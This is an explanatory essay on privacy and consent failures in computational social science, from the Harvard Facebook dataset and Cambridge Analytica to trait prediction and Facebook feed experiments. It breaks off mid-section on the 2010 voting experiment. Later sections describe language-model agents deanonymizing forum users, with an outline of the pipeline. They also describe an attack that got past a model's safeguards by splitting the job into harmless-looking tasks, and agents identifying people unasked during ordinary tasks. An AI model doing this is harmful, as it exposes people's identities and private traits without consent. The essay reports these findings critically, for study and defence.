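# What ethics failures in computational social science imply for AI that models or influences people

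## Research on people through their data: terms and rules

Computational social science is the study of social behaviour using large digital datasets, online experiments and computer simulation. Much of its data is recorded as people use phones, websites and payment cards. Lazer, Pentland and colleagues (2020) assessed the field in the journal *Science* and contrasted it with older quantitative work. A traditional survey analyst has a table with one row per person and usually assumes that the rows are independent. Computational social scientists also study text, images, movements and networks, and they model the ties between people. Lazer and colleagues credited the field with improving understanding of social inequality and the spread of disease, but wrote that it had failed to set out clear principles for collecting and analysing data about people.

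Some computational social science projects exposed people's private traits, or changed what they saw and felt, without asking them. AI systems can now do much of the same work, so these earlier failures are useful evidence of what goes wrong when someone learns to model people before there are settled rules for doing so.

### Observing, intervening, simulating

Researchers in the field do three basic things to or with people. They observe them, intervene on them, and simulate them.

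A researcher observes people by collecting digital traces, the records that ordinary activity leaves on computers, such as posts, purchases, searches and phone locations, without asking anyone to fill in a questionnaire. The sociologist Matthew Salganik, in *Digital is different*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, compares this to following a person around and noting where they go, what they buy, whom they talk to and what they read. Only governments with enormous budgets used to do this, but computers now do it routinely to millions of people. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, observes in this sense when it sorts posts by mood. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025) lists sentiment analysis and the prediction of social trends among the uses of such models in social science.

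A researcher intervenes by changing something in people's surroundings and measuring what they do next. Usually a computer decides at random who gets the change, so any later difference between the groups comes from the change or from chance. A field experiment is a randomised experiment done where people ordinarily act, such as a shopping site or a discussion forum, rather than in a laboratory or survey. An AI system intervenes when it writes a political message to suit one reader's age, job and opinions. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) cites research on how persuasive this kind of targeting is in its history of the subject.

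In a simulation, a researcher builds artificial people in software, lets them interact and observes what the group does. In older simulations, each artificial person followed a few coded rules. A language model can instead play a character from a written description, such as a retired teacher who distrusts banks, and hold an open conversation with the other characters. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) explains that such agents appeal to researchers because they stand in for people where real experiments would be slow, expensive or ethically difficult. Two systems in the 2025 survey are EconAgent, where the agents make the decisions in a simulated economy, and AgentHospital, where they act out the treatment of illness.

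According to the survey, one advantage of using models in psychological experiments is that it raises fewer ethical concerns. That is fair with regard to participants, since none are human. But people wrote the text the models learned from, and an official may apply the results to people who had no part in producing them.

An AI system's social-modeling capability is its ability to infer people's traits, predict or simulate their behaviour, or influence them, individually or in networks. These abilities support each other, because the data traces people leave supply the input for a simulation, which can help someone choose the message for an intervention.

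### Four principles

Computational social science was slow to write its own ethical rules. In *Don't "research fast and break things"*, David Leslie (2022) looked for them in the field's standard works and found that none of the 66 chapters in a four-volume collection from 2010 was about ethics. The principles researchers now cite come mostly from medicine and psychology.

The main source of these terms and rules is the *Belmont Report* (1979), the work of a national commission that the US Congress created in 1974 after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis to follow the untreated disease. Salganik writes in *Four principles* that the report became the intellectual basis of the Common Rule, the US regulations for most government-funded research on people. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still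 cites the report in the *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

The commission named three principles. An invented study helps show what each means online. Suppose a team wants to know whether polite automatic reminders make members of a large forum less abusive. Its software picks half the members at random and posts a reminder under any insult they write.

*Respect for persons* means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. The forum team should tell members about the study and let them decline. It should also find out whether any members are children, which is hard when everyone uses a pseudonym.

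*Beneficence* is an obligation to do no harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. A public reminder might humiliate someone or invite others to pile on. The team should send private messages instead if they would answer the research question just as well.

*Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate. A team would go against this principle if it experimented on a support forum for unemployed people simply because the forum's pages are easy to download.

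In a footnote, the commission declined to set policy for "social experimentation" because its problems might differ substantially from those of medical and behavioural research, and suggested that a successor body take up the matter. The commissioners could hardly have had social media in mind, but applying their principles to an online experiment means extending them to something close to what they set aside.

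A working group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security later adapted the principles to research on computers and networks. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) kept all three and added a fourth, *respect for law and public interest*. Under this principle, researchers should identify the laws, contracts and other agreements that apply to their work and design the study to respect them. They should also be open about their purposes, methods and results, and take responsibility for what they did. The forum team would read the site's terms of service, check privacy law in the countries where members live and publish its design. In a less noticed change, the group also wanted researchers to ask whether a study could harm any humans, including people who are not its subjects.

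Salganik does not treat every contract as binding. Another section of the textbook, *Respect for Law and Public Interest*, gives the example of two telephone companies whose terms once forbade customers to criticise them. Salganik also offers a rule of thumb for openness, which is that researchers should change a study's design if they would be uncomfortable seeing their procedures on the front page of their home-town newspaper.

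### Consent, deception and risk

Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in research, given after learning what it involves and while free to refuse. The Belmont commission broke it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Clicking "I agree" on a website is weak evidence of comprehension, because few people read the terms. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues add that consent to one research purpose does not carry over to another. But they allow a review board, the committee that checks research on people before it starts, to give some weight to what users accepted in a contract.

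Deception means misleading participants about the nature or purpose of a study, or keeping them unaware of it. The wording of the Common Rule in Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* covers both. There can be a good reason for it, since forum members who know that someone is counting their insults will probably write fewer. The commission accepted incomplete disclosure on three conditions:

- The study truly cannot reach its goals without it.
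- The researchers hide no risk that is more than minimal.
- They have an adequate plan for debriefing, where debriefing is appropriate.

It also told reviewers to distinguish disclosure that would ruin a study from disclosure that would only inconvenience the investigator. Researchers can often take a middle course by telling people, before they agree to a study, that some features will stay hidden until it ends.

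Debriefing is telling participants after a study what the researchers did and what they hid. The principle of respect for persons favours debriefing, but beneficence may not if the news itself would hurt participants. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues give the example of research on phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into giving up passwords. A researcher who sends fake phishing emails might argue that learning about the deception would hurt the subjects more than the deception itself did. A review board should probably be wary of that argument, because it also lets the researcher avoid an awkward conversation with the subjects.

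Minimal risk is the threshold for lighter review under US rules. HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) counts a study's risk as minimal if the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has described the potential for negative effects as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity.

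### What online research does to these terms

The older rules work best when a researcher can name the participants and talk to them. Online, that is often impossible.

The definition of minimal risk compares the harm of a study with the harms of ordinary life, but it doesn't account for the number of subjects. Salganik cites a review of laboratory experiments involving more than 100,000 people in total, in which the reviewer found a single adverse event, a student upset at losing money in an economic game. One online experiment can enrol more people than all those experiments combined. Suppose an intervention badly upsets one participant in 100,000. The risk to any one person may well count as minimal, but among a million participants the expected number of badly upset people is 10, and the researcher may have no way of finding them.

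Consent is also harder to get when a study involves more people. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues mention studies of traffic on a main internet line, where the data come from millions of users whom nobody could feasibly identify and ask. They accept that an ethics board may waive consent in such cases. A waiver seems reasonable for a study that counts data packets, but much less reasonable for an experiment on what people believe.

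Researchers who never meet their subjects also cannot see when one is confused, distressed or a minor. Leslie points out that comprehension tests and identity checks leave uncertainty, cause people to drop out and do not replace a conversation.

In purely observational work, researchers may have no contact with the people they study. ODISSEI, a Dutch research infrastructure for social science, discusses this in *Ethical Dimensions of Computational Social Science Research* as a feature of "found data", information that people generate passively while doing something else. Researchers often defend using such data by saying they were public. US law partly supports them, because HHS defines private information largely by what a person can reasonably expect others not to observe or publish. ODISSEI objects, following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, that people share information with expectations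 about where it will go. Someone who posts publicly about politics might accept being counted in a study of public opinion and still resent a researcher's guess about their mental health.

Anyone who shares information about themselves also reveals something about their contacts, and Lazer and colleagues ask what to do about this. A volunteer who donates a message archive also donates the messages other people sent them. There is no neat solution, because asking every correspondent for permission is impractical, and giving each of them a veto would stop the volunteer from sharing information about their own life.

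In an experiment, spillover is the effect of a treatment on people who did not receive it but are connected to someone who did. In the forum study, a member who never gets a reminder may read milder replies from one who does, and calm down as well. That person did not agree to anything. Spillover also biases the finding. If reminders calm both halves of the forum, the difference between them shrinks, and the team will underestimate the effect. It is unclear whether the law would count such a bystander as a human subject. HHS's definition covers a person about whom the investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses or generates. Someone whom the study affects but does not measure seems to fall outside it.

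### Who or what gets hurt

Leslie sorts the ethical challenges of computational social science into five groups, and the first three work well as a list of the kinds of harm.

Harm to *research subjects* covers privacy, anonymity and consent. Leslie stresses that removing names from a dataset protects people less than it appears to, because someone can still identify them by combining it with other datasets. New data keep appearing, so a file that is safe when published may expose its subjects years later. A risk assessment made before the study starts cannot fully account for this later exposure.

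Harm to *affected individuals and communities* reaches people who were never in the dataset. Leslie's examples include advertising that exploits emotional weak spots, workers who stop speaking openly because software monitors them, and the carbon emissions of heavy computing. Most of these harms come from companies and governments, so they are better evidence of what the methods do outside academia than of what academics have done with them. Leslie argues that academic research is connected to these uses because social scientists' measurements inform theories, engineers build algorithms on the theories, and the algorithms change the behaviour that the scientists set out to measure. This is plausible in general but very hard to trace for any single study. It means that good consent is not enough. Even if every volunteer whose data trains a trait-guessing model fully agreed, the harm would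 fall on the strangers whose traits someone later guesses with it.

Harm to the *quality of knowledge* is easier to overlook because it may not hurt anyone in the study. Researchers can mistake automated accounts for people, believe users who lie about who they are, or treat the effects of a platform's ranking software as users' own choices. Leslie also describes a habit of trusting a dataset because it is enormous, although size doesn't correct bad sampling. The damage comes when a government or company acts on the wrong answer. This may be the main danger of simulation, since a simulated public that misrepresents poor people could influence a policy that poor people have to live under.

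Leslie's other two groups, research integrity and research equity, are more about the conditions that make such harms likely. The equity group includes the problem of samples that miss people with little online presence, so that the results hide the inequalities they face. The integrity group covers researchers' dependence on the companies and public bodies that control their data, computing and funding. Lazer and colleagues hold that no company should be able to veto a paper's contents, but concede that every data-sharing agreement involves some negotiation over which questions researchers may study.

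## Collecting social data and inferring private traits

Researchers can harm people without experimenting on them, by publishing records that identify someone, collecting records about one person through another, or inferring something private from harmless-looking records. Academics and companies did all three between 2008 and 2016, often with some form of permission. Language models have since made it much cheaper to work out who wrote a piece of text and what the writer is like.

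### Releasing a dataset

In September 2008, a team from Harvard University and the University of California, Los Angeles released the "Tastes, Ties, and Time" dataset. It contained Facebook profiles from a class of 1,640 first-year students at a college the team did not name. The team had downloaded the profiles in 2006 and planned to repeat this every year until the class graduated. It also added housing records so that sociologists could compare online friendships with who lived near whom. The National Science Foundation partly funded the work and required the team to share its data.

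As precautions, the team replaced names with numbers, removed email addresses and phone numbers, held back the labels for students' cultural tastes until 2011, and made users of the data promise not to identify anyone. Harvard's review board and Facebook approved the project, but Salganik notes in *Bit by Bit* that the students had not given informed consent.

*But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) describes how critics identified the college within days, without opening the dataset. The team had posted its codebook, which explains the variables, where anyone could download it. The codebook showed a private, co-educational college with a class of 1,640 students, and another description placed the college in New England. A search of an online college directory left seven candidates. The codebook also listed the students' majors, including Near Eastern Languages and Civilizations and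 Organismic and Evolutionary Biology, and only Harvard offered that set. In a recorded talk, the project's leader, Jason Kaufman, described Harvard's unusual way of assigning housing, which confirmed the guess.

Knowing the college makes it much easier to identify individual students, though Zimmer did not try to. The class had only one student each from Delaware, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana and Wyoming, and only one who identified as Albanian, one as Iranian and one as Nepali. A local newspaper might well have reported that a student from Wyoming was going to Harvard. Anyone who read the student's name there could find the matching row in the data and learn the student's political views and sexual interests.

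Students with more ordinary backgrounds were also at risk of being identified, because even a few attributes can combine in many ways. Suppose the 1,640 students were spread evenly over two genders, 40 majors and 50 home states, which gives 2 × 40 × 50 = 4,000 possible combinations. A student is unique if all 1,639 others have a different combination, and the chance of that is (1 − 1/4,000)^1,639, or about 66%. Three facts that any classmate would know would therefore be enough to single out about two-thirds of the class. Real students are less evenly spread, so economics majors from Massachusetts would be harder to single out, but the dataset also included ethnicity, housing and friendships. Zimmer notes that Latanya Sweeney had shown that birth date, gender and ZIP code could identify 87% of people in the United States.

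Kaufman replied that the team had taken only what was already on Facebook, and compared the work to sitting in a public square and taking notes on passers-by. Zimmer objected that the assistants who downloaded the profiles belonged to the college's own Facebook network, so they could probably see profiles that students had opened only to that network. He also rejected the comparison to a public square, because the team worked through a list of the whole class rather than noting whoever happened to walk past, and recorded things that no passer-by could see.

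Zimmer also argued that taking information out of the setting people meant it for is an affront to their dignity, even if nobody misuses it. His point about network access doesn't depend on this argument, which not everyone will accept. Some students had probably used a privacy setting to keep outsiders from seeing their profiles, and the project bypassed it. Zimmer could not find out whether Harvard's review board had noticed this. The team stopped approving requests for the data in October 2008, and the dataset was still offline a year later.

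The argument that the data were already public came back in 2016, when two Danish researchers, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær, posted data from nearly 70,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid. The file included political leanings, drug use and intimate sexual details, as well as usernames, which Kirkegaard considered scientifically interesting. Hackett (2016), in *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users*, found the defence only partly true. A search engine could find users' ages, photos and sexual orientation, but the site showed answers to some 2,600 survey questions only to logged-in members who had answered the same questions themselves.

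Vice's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published* reports that Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed he could tie the sexual histories of over 10,000 users to their real names with 90% accuracy. Weingart made the claim in a tweet and did not publish a test of it, but it is plausible because many people reuse a username across sites.

The safeguards of academic research barely applied. Kirkegaard was a master's student working on the project in his spare time, and his university said his actions were his own responsibility. According to Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016), he also edited the journal he submitted the paper to. OkCupid got the data taken down by filing a copyright claim. Copyright law protects a company's content, and it was luck that OkCupid's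 interests matched its users' in this case. A takedown also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### Access through friends

Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that sold voter profiles to US campaigns. In 2014 it wanted personality scores for American voters, and its parent group hired Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge who already had an app on Facebook. A complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), sets out how the scheme worked:

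1. A survey company recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars to answer questions about their personality and politics.
2. The survey asked them to let Kogan's app download their Facebook data. Half of the participants refused at first, so the organisers added a promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app then collected each person's Facebook user ID, which leads directly to their profile.
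3. The app also collected the names, genders, birth dates, cities and Likes of the participants' Facebook friends. A Like is a user's public endorsement of a page, such as one for a band or a politician.
4. Kogan trained a model on the participants, for whom he had both survey answers and Likes. He then used it to score the friends, for whom he had only Likes.
5. The organisers matched the scores to US voter records.

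Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would stop giving apps data about users' friends, but existing apps kept that access for another year. The FTC considered this continued access one reason Kogan was an attractive partner.

According to the FTC, the app collected data on 50–65 million friends of its 250,000–270,000 American users. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also investigated. In a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) put the number of app users worldwide at some 300,000 and cited Facebook's estimate that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people. If the estimate is right, fewer than four in every thousand of those people had agreed to share data with the app. Facebook counted 1,040 app users in the UK and at least a million people affected there, many of them presumably reached through friends abroad.

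LexBlog's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) reports that the commissioners unanimously found that Cambridge Analytica had broken the law against deceptive practices. The deception over the app was a false promise to the people who authorised it. Their tens of millions of friends never saw the promise, so in that narrow sense they were not lied to. A law against deception therefore fits badly in cases like this, where most of the people affected were told nothing.

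Even an honest app would have had a consent problem, because its users were also giving away their friends' information. Suppose you have 200 friends, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of installing an app that collects friends' data. The chance that at least one installs it is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If each friend's chance is one in a hundred, the figure rises to 87%. Your own caution doesn't change these odds unless you know about the setting that blocks such sharing and switch it on.

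A Facebook user who leaves a default sharing setting alone has not agreed to let a consultancy score their personality for a political campaign. Facebook could reply that the friends had a choice, since the app could not reach people who had restricted sharing in their privacy controls, but not changing a setting is weak evidence of agreement.

Facebook limited apps to the data of the people who install them, but this solves only part of the problem. Kogan trained a model on data from people who took part, then used it to score the personalities of people who had not. Anyone who obtains nonparticipants' Likes some other way can still score them like this. Fines and further limits on data access followed, but neither removes the general relationship between Likes and personality from a model that has already learned it.

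### Predicting traits from Likes

Kogan's method followed research at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and Likes through an app. They had an average of 170 Likes each, and smaller groups also completed tests and surveys.

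The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 if the person had liked the page and a 0 if not. They then used singular-value decomposition, a technique for compressing large tables, to reduce the columns to 100 summary scores. Each score reflects a set of pages that tend to attract the same people. They then fitted a regression to predict a trait from the scores and tested it on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

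| Groups the model had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| Users whose parents did or did not separate before they were 21 | 60% |

These percentages measure how often the model ranks a pair of people correctly. In 88% of randomly chosen pairs of one gay man and one straight man, it gives the gay man the higher score for being gay, where a coin toss would get 50%. This does not mean that 88% of the men it labels gay are gay.

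The model inferred sexual orientation mostly from popular pages that were each only slightly informative, such as Britney Spears's, since fewer than 5% of users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. Liking curly fries, which has no obvious connection to intelligence, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. People can't easily avoid such inferences because they don't know which Likes to hide. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies, governments or a user's own friends could make these predictions without consent, and that even a wrong one might endanger someone's life.

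Personality was harder to predict. The researchers measured accuracy here as a correlation, which is 0 when predictions are useless and 1 when they are perfect. For openness to experience, it was 0.43, close to the 0.50 they reported between people's scores on two sittings of the personality questionnaire. For most other personality traits, it was about half the correlation between sittings.

A later study applied similar methods to faces and caused much more controversy. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used a neural network to extract features from 35,326 photographs from a dating site. Given one photo of each person, their classifier could tell a gay man from a straight man in 81% of pairs, and a lesbian from a straight woman in 71%. Human judges were right in 61% and 54% of pairs, respectively. Two large LGBTQ organisations called the work "junk science".

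Researchers also disagreed about what the classifier had detected. Wang and Kosinski argued that it used both fixed features, such as the shape of the nose, and changeable ones, such as grooming. They also discussed a theory that hormones before birth affect both faces and orientation. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, suspected a simpler explanation. *A Replication Study* (2019) recounts their point that taking a selfie from a different angle can make the chin look larger and the nose shorter. The three critics also surveyed people on grooming and lifestyle, and found that eight yes/no questions could distinguish lesbian from straight women with 70% accuracy, almost the same as the classifier's.

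That undercuts the theory about hormones but not the claim that the classifier works. *A Replication Study* found that models could predict orientation from an independent set of photos, and Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, count it as one of two successful replications. The safest conclusion is that a program could often distinguish the photos that gay and straight people choose for dating sites. These results don't show that it would do as well on passport photos or security footage. But someone living under a government that punishes homosexuality faces much the same danger whether the program picked up a jawline or a pair of glasses.

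According to the public broadcaster KQED, the American Psychological Association, the journal's publisher, let publication go ahead after checking the documents showing that a review board had vetted the study. That review did not settle the matter, because a board can check how researchers treated the people in their photos, but the main risk is to other people on whom someone might later use the method.

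### Why most flags for a rare condition are false

In October 2014 the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter. Once a user signed up, the app scanned tweets from everyone the user followed for phrases that might signal distress, and emailed the user a link to any tweet that contained one. The charity wanted friends to notice cries for help that they would otherwise miss.

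As with Kogan's app, one person signed up for the Samaritans app and it examined many others. It scanned their tweets without asking or telling them. Critics objected that it guessed at strangers' mental health, and that a stalker or abusive ex-partner could sign up to learn when a target was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app after little more than a week.

An app like this would also have a statistical problem, even if everyone had consented. Suppose software scans a million accounts, and one in every thousand belongs to someone at serious risk of suicide. Suppose also that it flags 90% of the people at risk and only 5% of everyone else, which is much better than phrase-matching is likely to do.

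| | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flags are correct, which is 1.8%. The software makes few mistakes about any one person, but there are 999 people not at risk for every person who is, so even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the true cases do. In general, if a fraction *p* of people have a condition, and the software flags a fraction *s* of those who have it and *f* of those who don't, the share of flags that are correct is

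*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Cutting the false-flag rate to a tenth, from 5% to 0.5%, raises the share to only 15%.

Such software may still be useful. A flagged person in this example is about 18 times as likely to be at risk as a random person, and a kind message to someone who is fine does little harm. A mistaken flag could do much more harm if it led to a police visit or reached an employer.

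The same calculation applies to the Likes model. About 4.3% of the men in the sample had said on Facebook that they were interested only in men. A model that ranks 88% of pairs correctly can, under standard assumptions, correctly flag about 80% of gay men while wrongly flagging about 20% of straight men. Among 10,000 men, it would correctly flag 344 and wrongly flag 1,914, so about 85% of the men it labelled gay would be straight. A government that used these labels to persecute gay men would also persecute a larger number of straight men. A stricter cut-off would wrongly flag fewer straight men but miss more gay men.

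### Doubts about Cambridge Analytica's targeting

The evidence of how well Cambridge Analytica knew American voters is much less impressive than its leaders' boasts, which many of the firm's critics believed.

Personality is hard to predict from online behaviour. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports on two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. One found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits, and the other found an average of about 0.3. With a correlation of 0.3, a model that classifies people as above or below average on a trait will be right about 60% of the time, rising to about 63% at 0.4. An advertiser might profit from that accuracy across millions of people, but it is far too low to identify what each voter fears.

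The ICO reached similar conclusions from the firm's files. Its investigators examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data to try to reconstruct what the firm had done. The ICO wrote in its letter that the firm had mostly used standard methods from freely available software. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The firm had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. Some of the firm's staff doubted the models and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

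The ICO also found that the firm had no part in the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union beyond some initial enquiries about UK Independence Party membership data. The data Kogan shared were about US voters, so the firm could not have used them in the referendum. In the United States, the firm used Kogan's data to score voters on partisanship and other traits. It probably meant to use the scores to target advertisements, but the ICO could not determine which data, if any, were used in a particular part of a campaign.

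The ICO's investigation had limits. Several senior figures refused interviews, and some of the devices were damaged or encrypted. Byline Times (2020) called the inquiry shallow and too ready to accept a company's testimony, though the complaint was mainly about AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had worked with Cambridge Analytica. More importantly, the ICO investigated how people handled data and didn't measure whether an advertisement changed anyone's vote. Nobody can now run the randomised experiment that would show this.

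The case is good evidence of a privacy failure, which harmed the people whose data the app took whether or not the product worked. It is poor evidence that personality profiles win elections, but someone who concludes from it that profiling never works may not notice when better tools arrive.

### Language models and ordinary posts

Kosinski and colleagues needed data from tens of thousands of volunteers, many with known traits, before their model could predict anything. A language model can guess someone's traits from their posts straight away, and it works on ordinary text rather than the structured table the Likes model needed.

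Lermen, Swanson and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a 2025 system that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 people rated what a system had inferred about them from social media, giving it an average of 4.73 on a scale from 0 to 5. That sample is tiny, and people may be generous when they rate vague descriptions of themselves. In a covert experiment on Reddit, researchers used this kind of inference to tailor arguments to individual users.

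People also reveal a lot to chatbots. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess about a user was right for 76.5% of 2,166 attributes. It was right for 80.4% of demographic and economic attributes and 74.6% of mental health attributes, which people tend to describe indirectly. Its first guess about how often someone got social or emotional support was right only 39.6% of the time. One of its first three guesses was right for 94.3% of all attributes, but this is less impressive because some questions have only a few possible answers.

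Personality remains difficult to infer. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments and found gender and age easier to predict than personality, for which predictions depended more on the topic. They suspect that larger models can infer more, but did not test this. None of these studies shows that language models have made personality scores much more accurate than the kind Cambridge Analytica sold.

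The biggest change is in identifying people. Researchers had known for years that this takes little data. In one study of mobile phone records, four times and locations were enough to single out 95% of people. But such attacks needed structured data or hours of investigation, so most people who posted under a pseudonym were safe because nobody would make the effort to identify them.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify people from anonymized forum profiles. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles. They then gave a description of each person to the agent, a language model that can search the web and act on its own. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and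 named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right. In most of the remaining cases, it declined to guess.

The researchers also built a pipeline that works without web search, to see what the language model adds. It has four steps:

1. A language model summarises a person's posts, keeping details such as job, location and interests.
2. The system turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the closest candidates.
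3. A language model compares the closest candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The system estimates how confident it should be in each match, and discards the doubtful ones.

Researchers tested a method that searches for candidate accounts, then has a model read them and reason about them. They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with their owners' accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the accounts. The search step alone found 4.4%, and an older statistical method found 0.1%, so the gain came mostly from the model's reading and reasoning.

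People who had posted links to their LinkedIn profiles probably cared less about anonymity than most, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are easier to find. In a harder test, they matched users of a large Reddit film forum with their own posts in smaller film forums, using only their opinions of films. At 99% accuracy, the pipeline found just 2.8% of them. At 90% accuracy, the share it found rose with the number of films people had mentioned in both places, from 3.1% for one film to 48.1% for ten or more.

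Rare matches raise the base-rate problem again. An attacker usually doesn't know whether a person has a second account. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, a version of their attack would find at least 9% of the matches, and 90% of the names it gave would be right. They should be more cautious about this estimate. To reach that accuracy, the attack could wrongly name only about one in a million of the people who have no match. The researchers tested about 5,000 such people, so the estimate must rest on seeing no errors among them. If the true error rate were one in 10,000, they would still probably have seen no errors, but only about 8% of the names would be right. The attack may work very well when matches are this rare, but a test of this size is too small to show it.

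Attacks have been less successful on people who really expected anonymity. The AI company Anthropic released 1,250 transcripts of interviews about how people use AI, after removing some identifying details. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports an attack on all of them that found verifiable evidence of identity in 53, or about 4%. The risk was higher for scientists, whose projects an AI agent can match to published papers. Lermen and colleagues picked 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and believe they correctly identified nine.

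Removing names from chatbot prompts also gives some users little protection. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a provider could link anonymous prompts to the people who wrote them. The attack linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in one dataset but only about 10% in another. It also accepted 10% of false matches, so false matches would far outnumber true ones in any large group where true matches are rare.

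All of this costs little. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1–4 per profile. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes a system that builds a detailed profile of a named person for less than $3, with about 93% of its facts correct. Human experts made no errors but found much less information.

Mass profiling was already cheap before language models. Cambridge Analytica and its parent spent just over $500,000 on a project that covered at least 30 million identifiable Americans, or about two cents each. They got a rough personality score for each person, but they had to pay for a survey, train a model and use an old app with special access. A language model costs perhaps a hundred times more per person, but its user doesn't have to do any of this and gets specific facts, sometimes including a name. People can now afford to investigate one particular person, such as an ex-partner or a critic,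 and a detailed enough profile can also be the basis for a model that imitates that person.

The attacker also needs less skill. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisits a famous case in which researchers identified people from film ratings that Netflix had released without names. In the version with the least information about each person, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the older matching method. Agents also sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked. A user could therefore expose someone by accident, which rarely happened when identifying people took expertise and effort.

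AI companies can train their models to refuse such requests, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this will stop a determined attacker. Their pipeline uses requests for summaries, searches and rankings, which individually look like ordinary office work. An earlier attack on the Anthropic interviews got past a model's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. Anyone planning to release a dataset of posts or interviews would be sensible to test it with an attack like this first, since nobody can take the data back afterwards.

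## Experiments that change a social media feed

A company that runs a social network can collect its users' data and guess their traits, and it can also change what they see. Facebook changed users' feeds in two famous experiments with academic researchers, one on voting in 2010 and one on emotions in 2012. Both found tiny effects. The voting experiment probably had larger consequences, but the emotion experiment caused far more anger.

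A social media feed is a list of posts that software selects and orders, because a user's friends usually write more than anyone has time to read. In a feed experiment, randomly chosen users see something different, such as an extra banner or fewer posts of a certain kind. Researchers measure the effect from records of ordinary behaviour, such as clicks, posts or public lists of who voted.

Random assignment matters here because friends tend to be alike. If people whose friends vote are more likely to vote, their friends may have influenced them, or politically minded people may befriend one another. When researchers randomly choose whose friends see a message, the second explanation can't account for a difference in voting between the groups.

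Feed experiments also tend to have high *ecological validity*, the extent to which a study's results hold in ordinary life. Participants don't know that anyone is testing them, so they use the site as they normally would, but they also haven't agreed to take part.

### A banner on election day

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, every adult in the United States who opened Facebook entered an experiment. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, divided them into three groups:

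- The *social message* group (60,055,176 people) saw a banner that encouraged them to vote. It had a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked the button, and photos of up to six friends who had done so.
- The *informational message* group (611,044 people) saw the same banner without the photos.
- The control group (613,096 people) saw no banner.

In the social message group, 20.04% of people clicked "I Voted", compared with 17.96% of those who saw the banner without photos. But clicking the button tells your friends that you voted, so some people may have clicked it to look good. The researchers therefore matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher in the social message group than in the control group. The banner without photos had no measurable effect on turnout.

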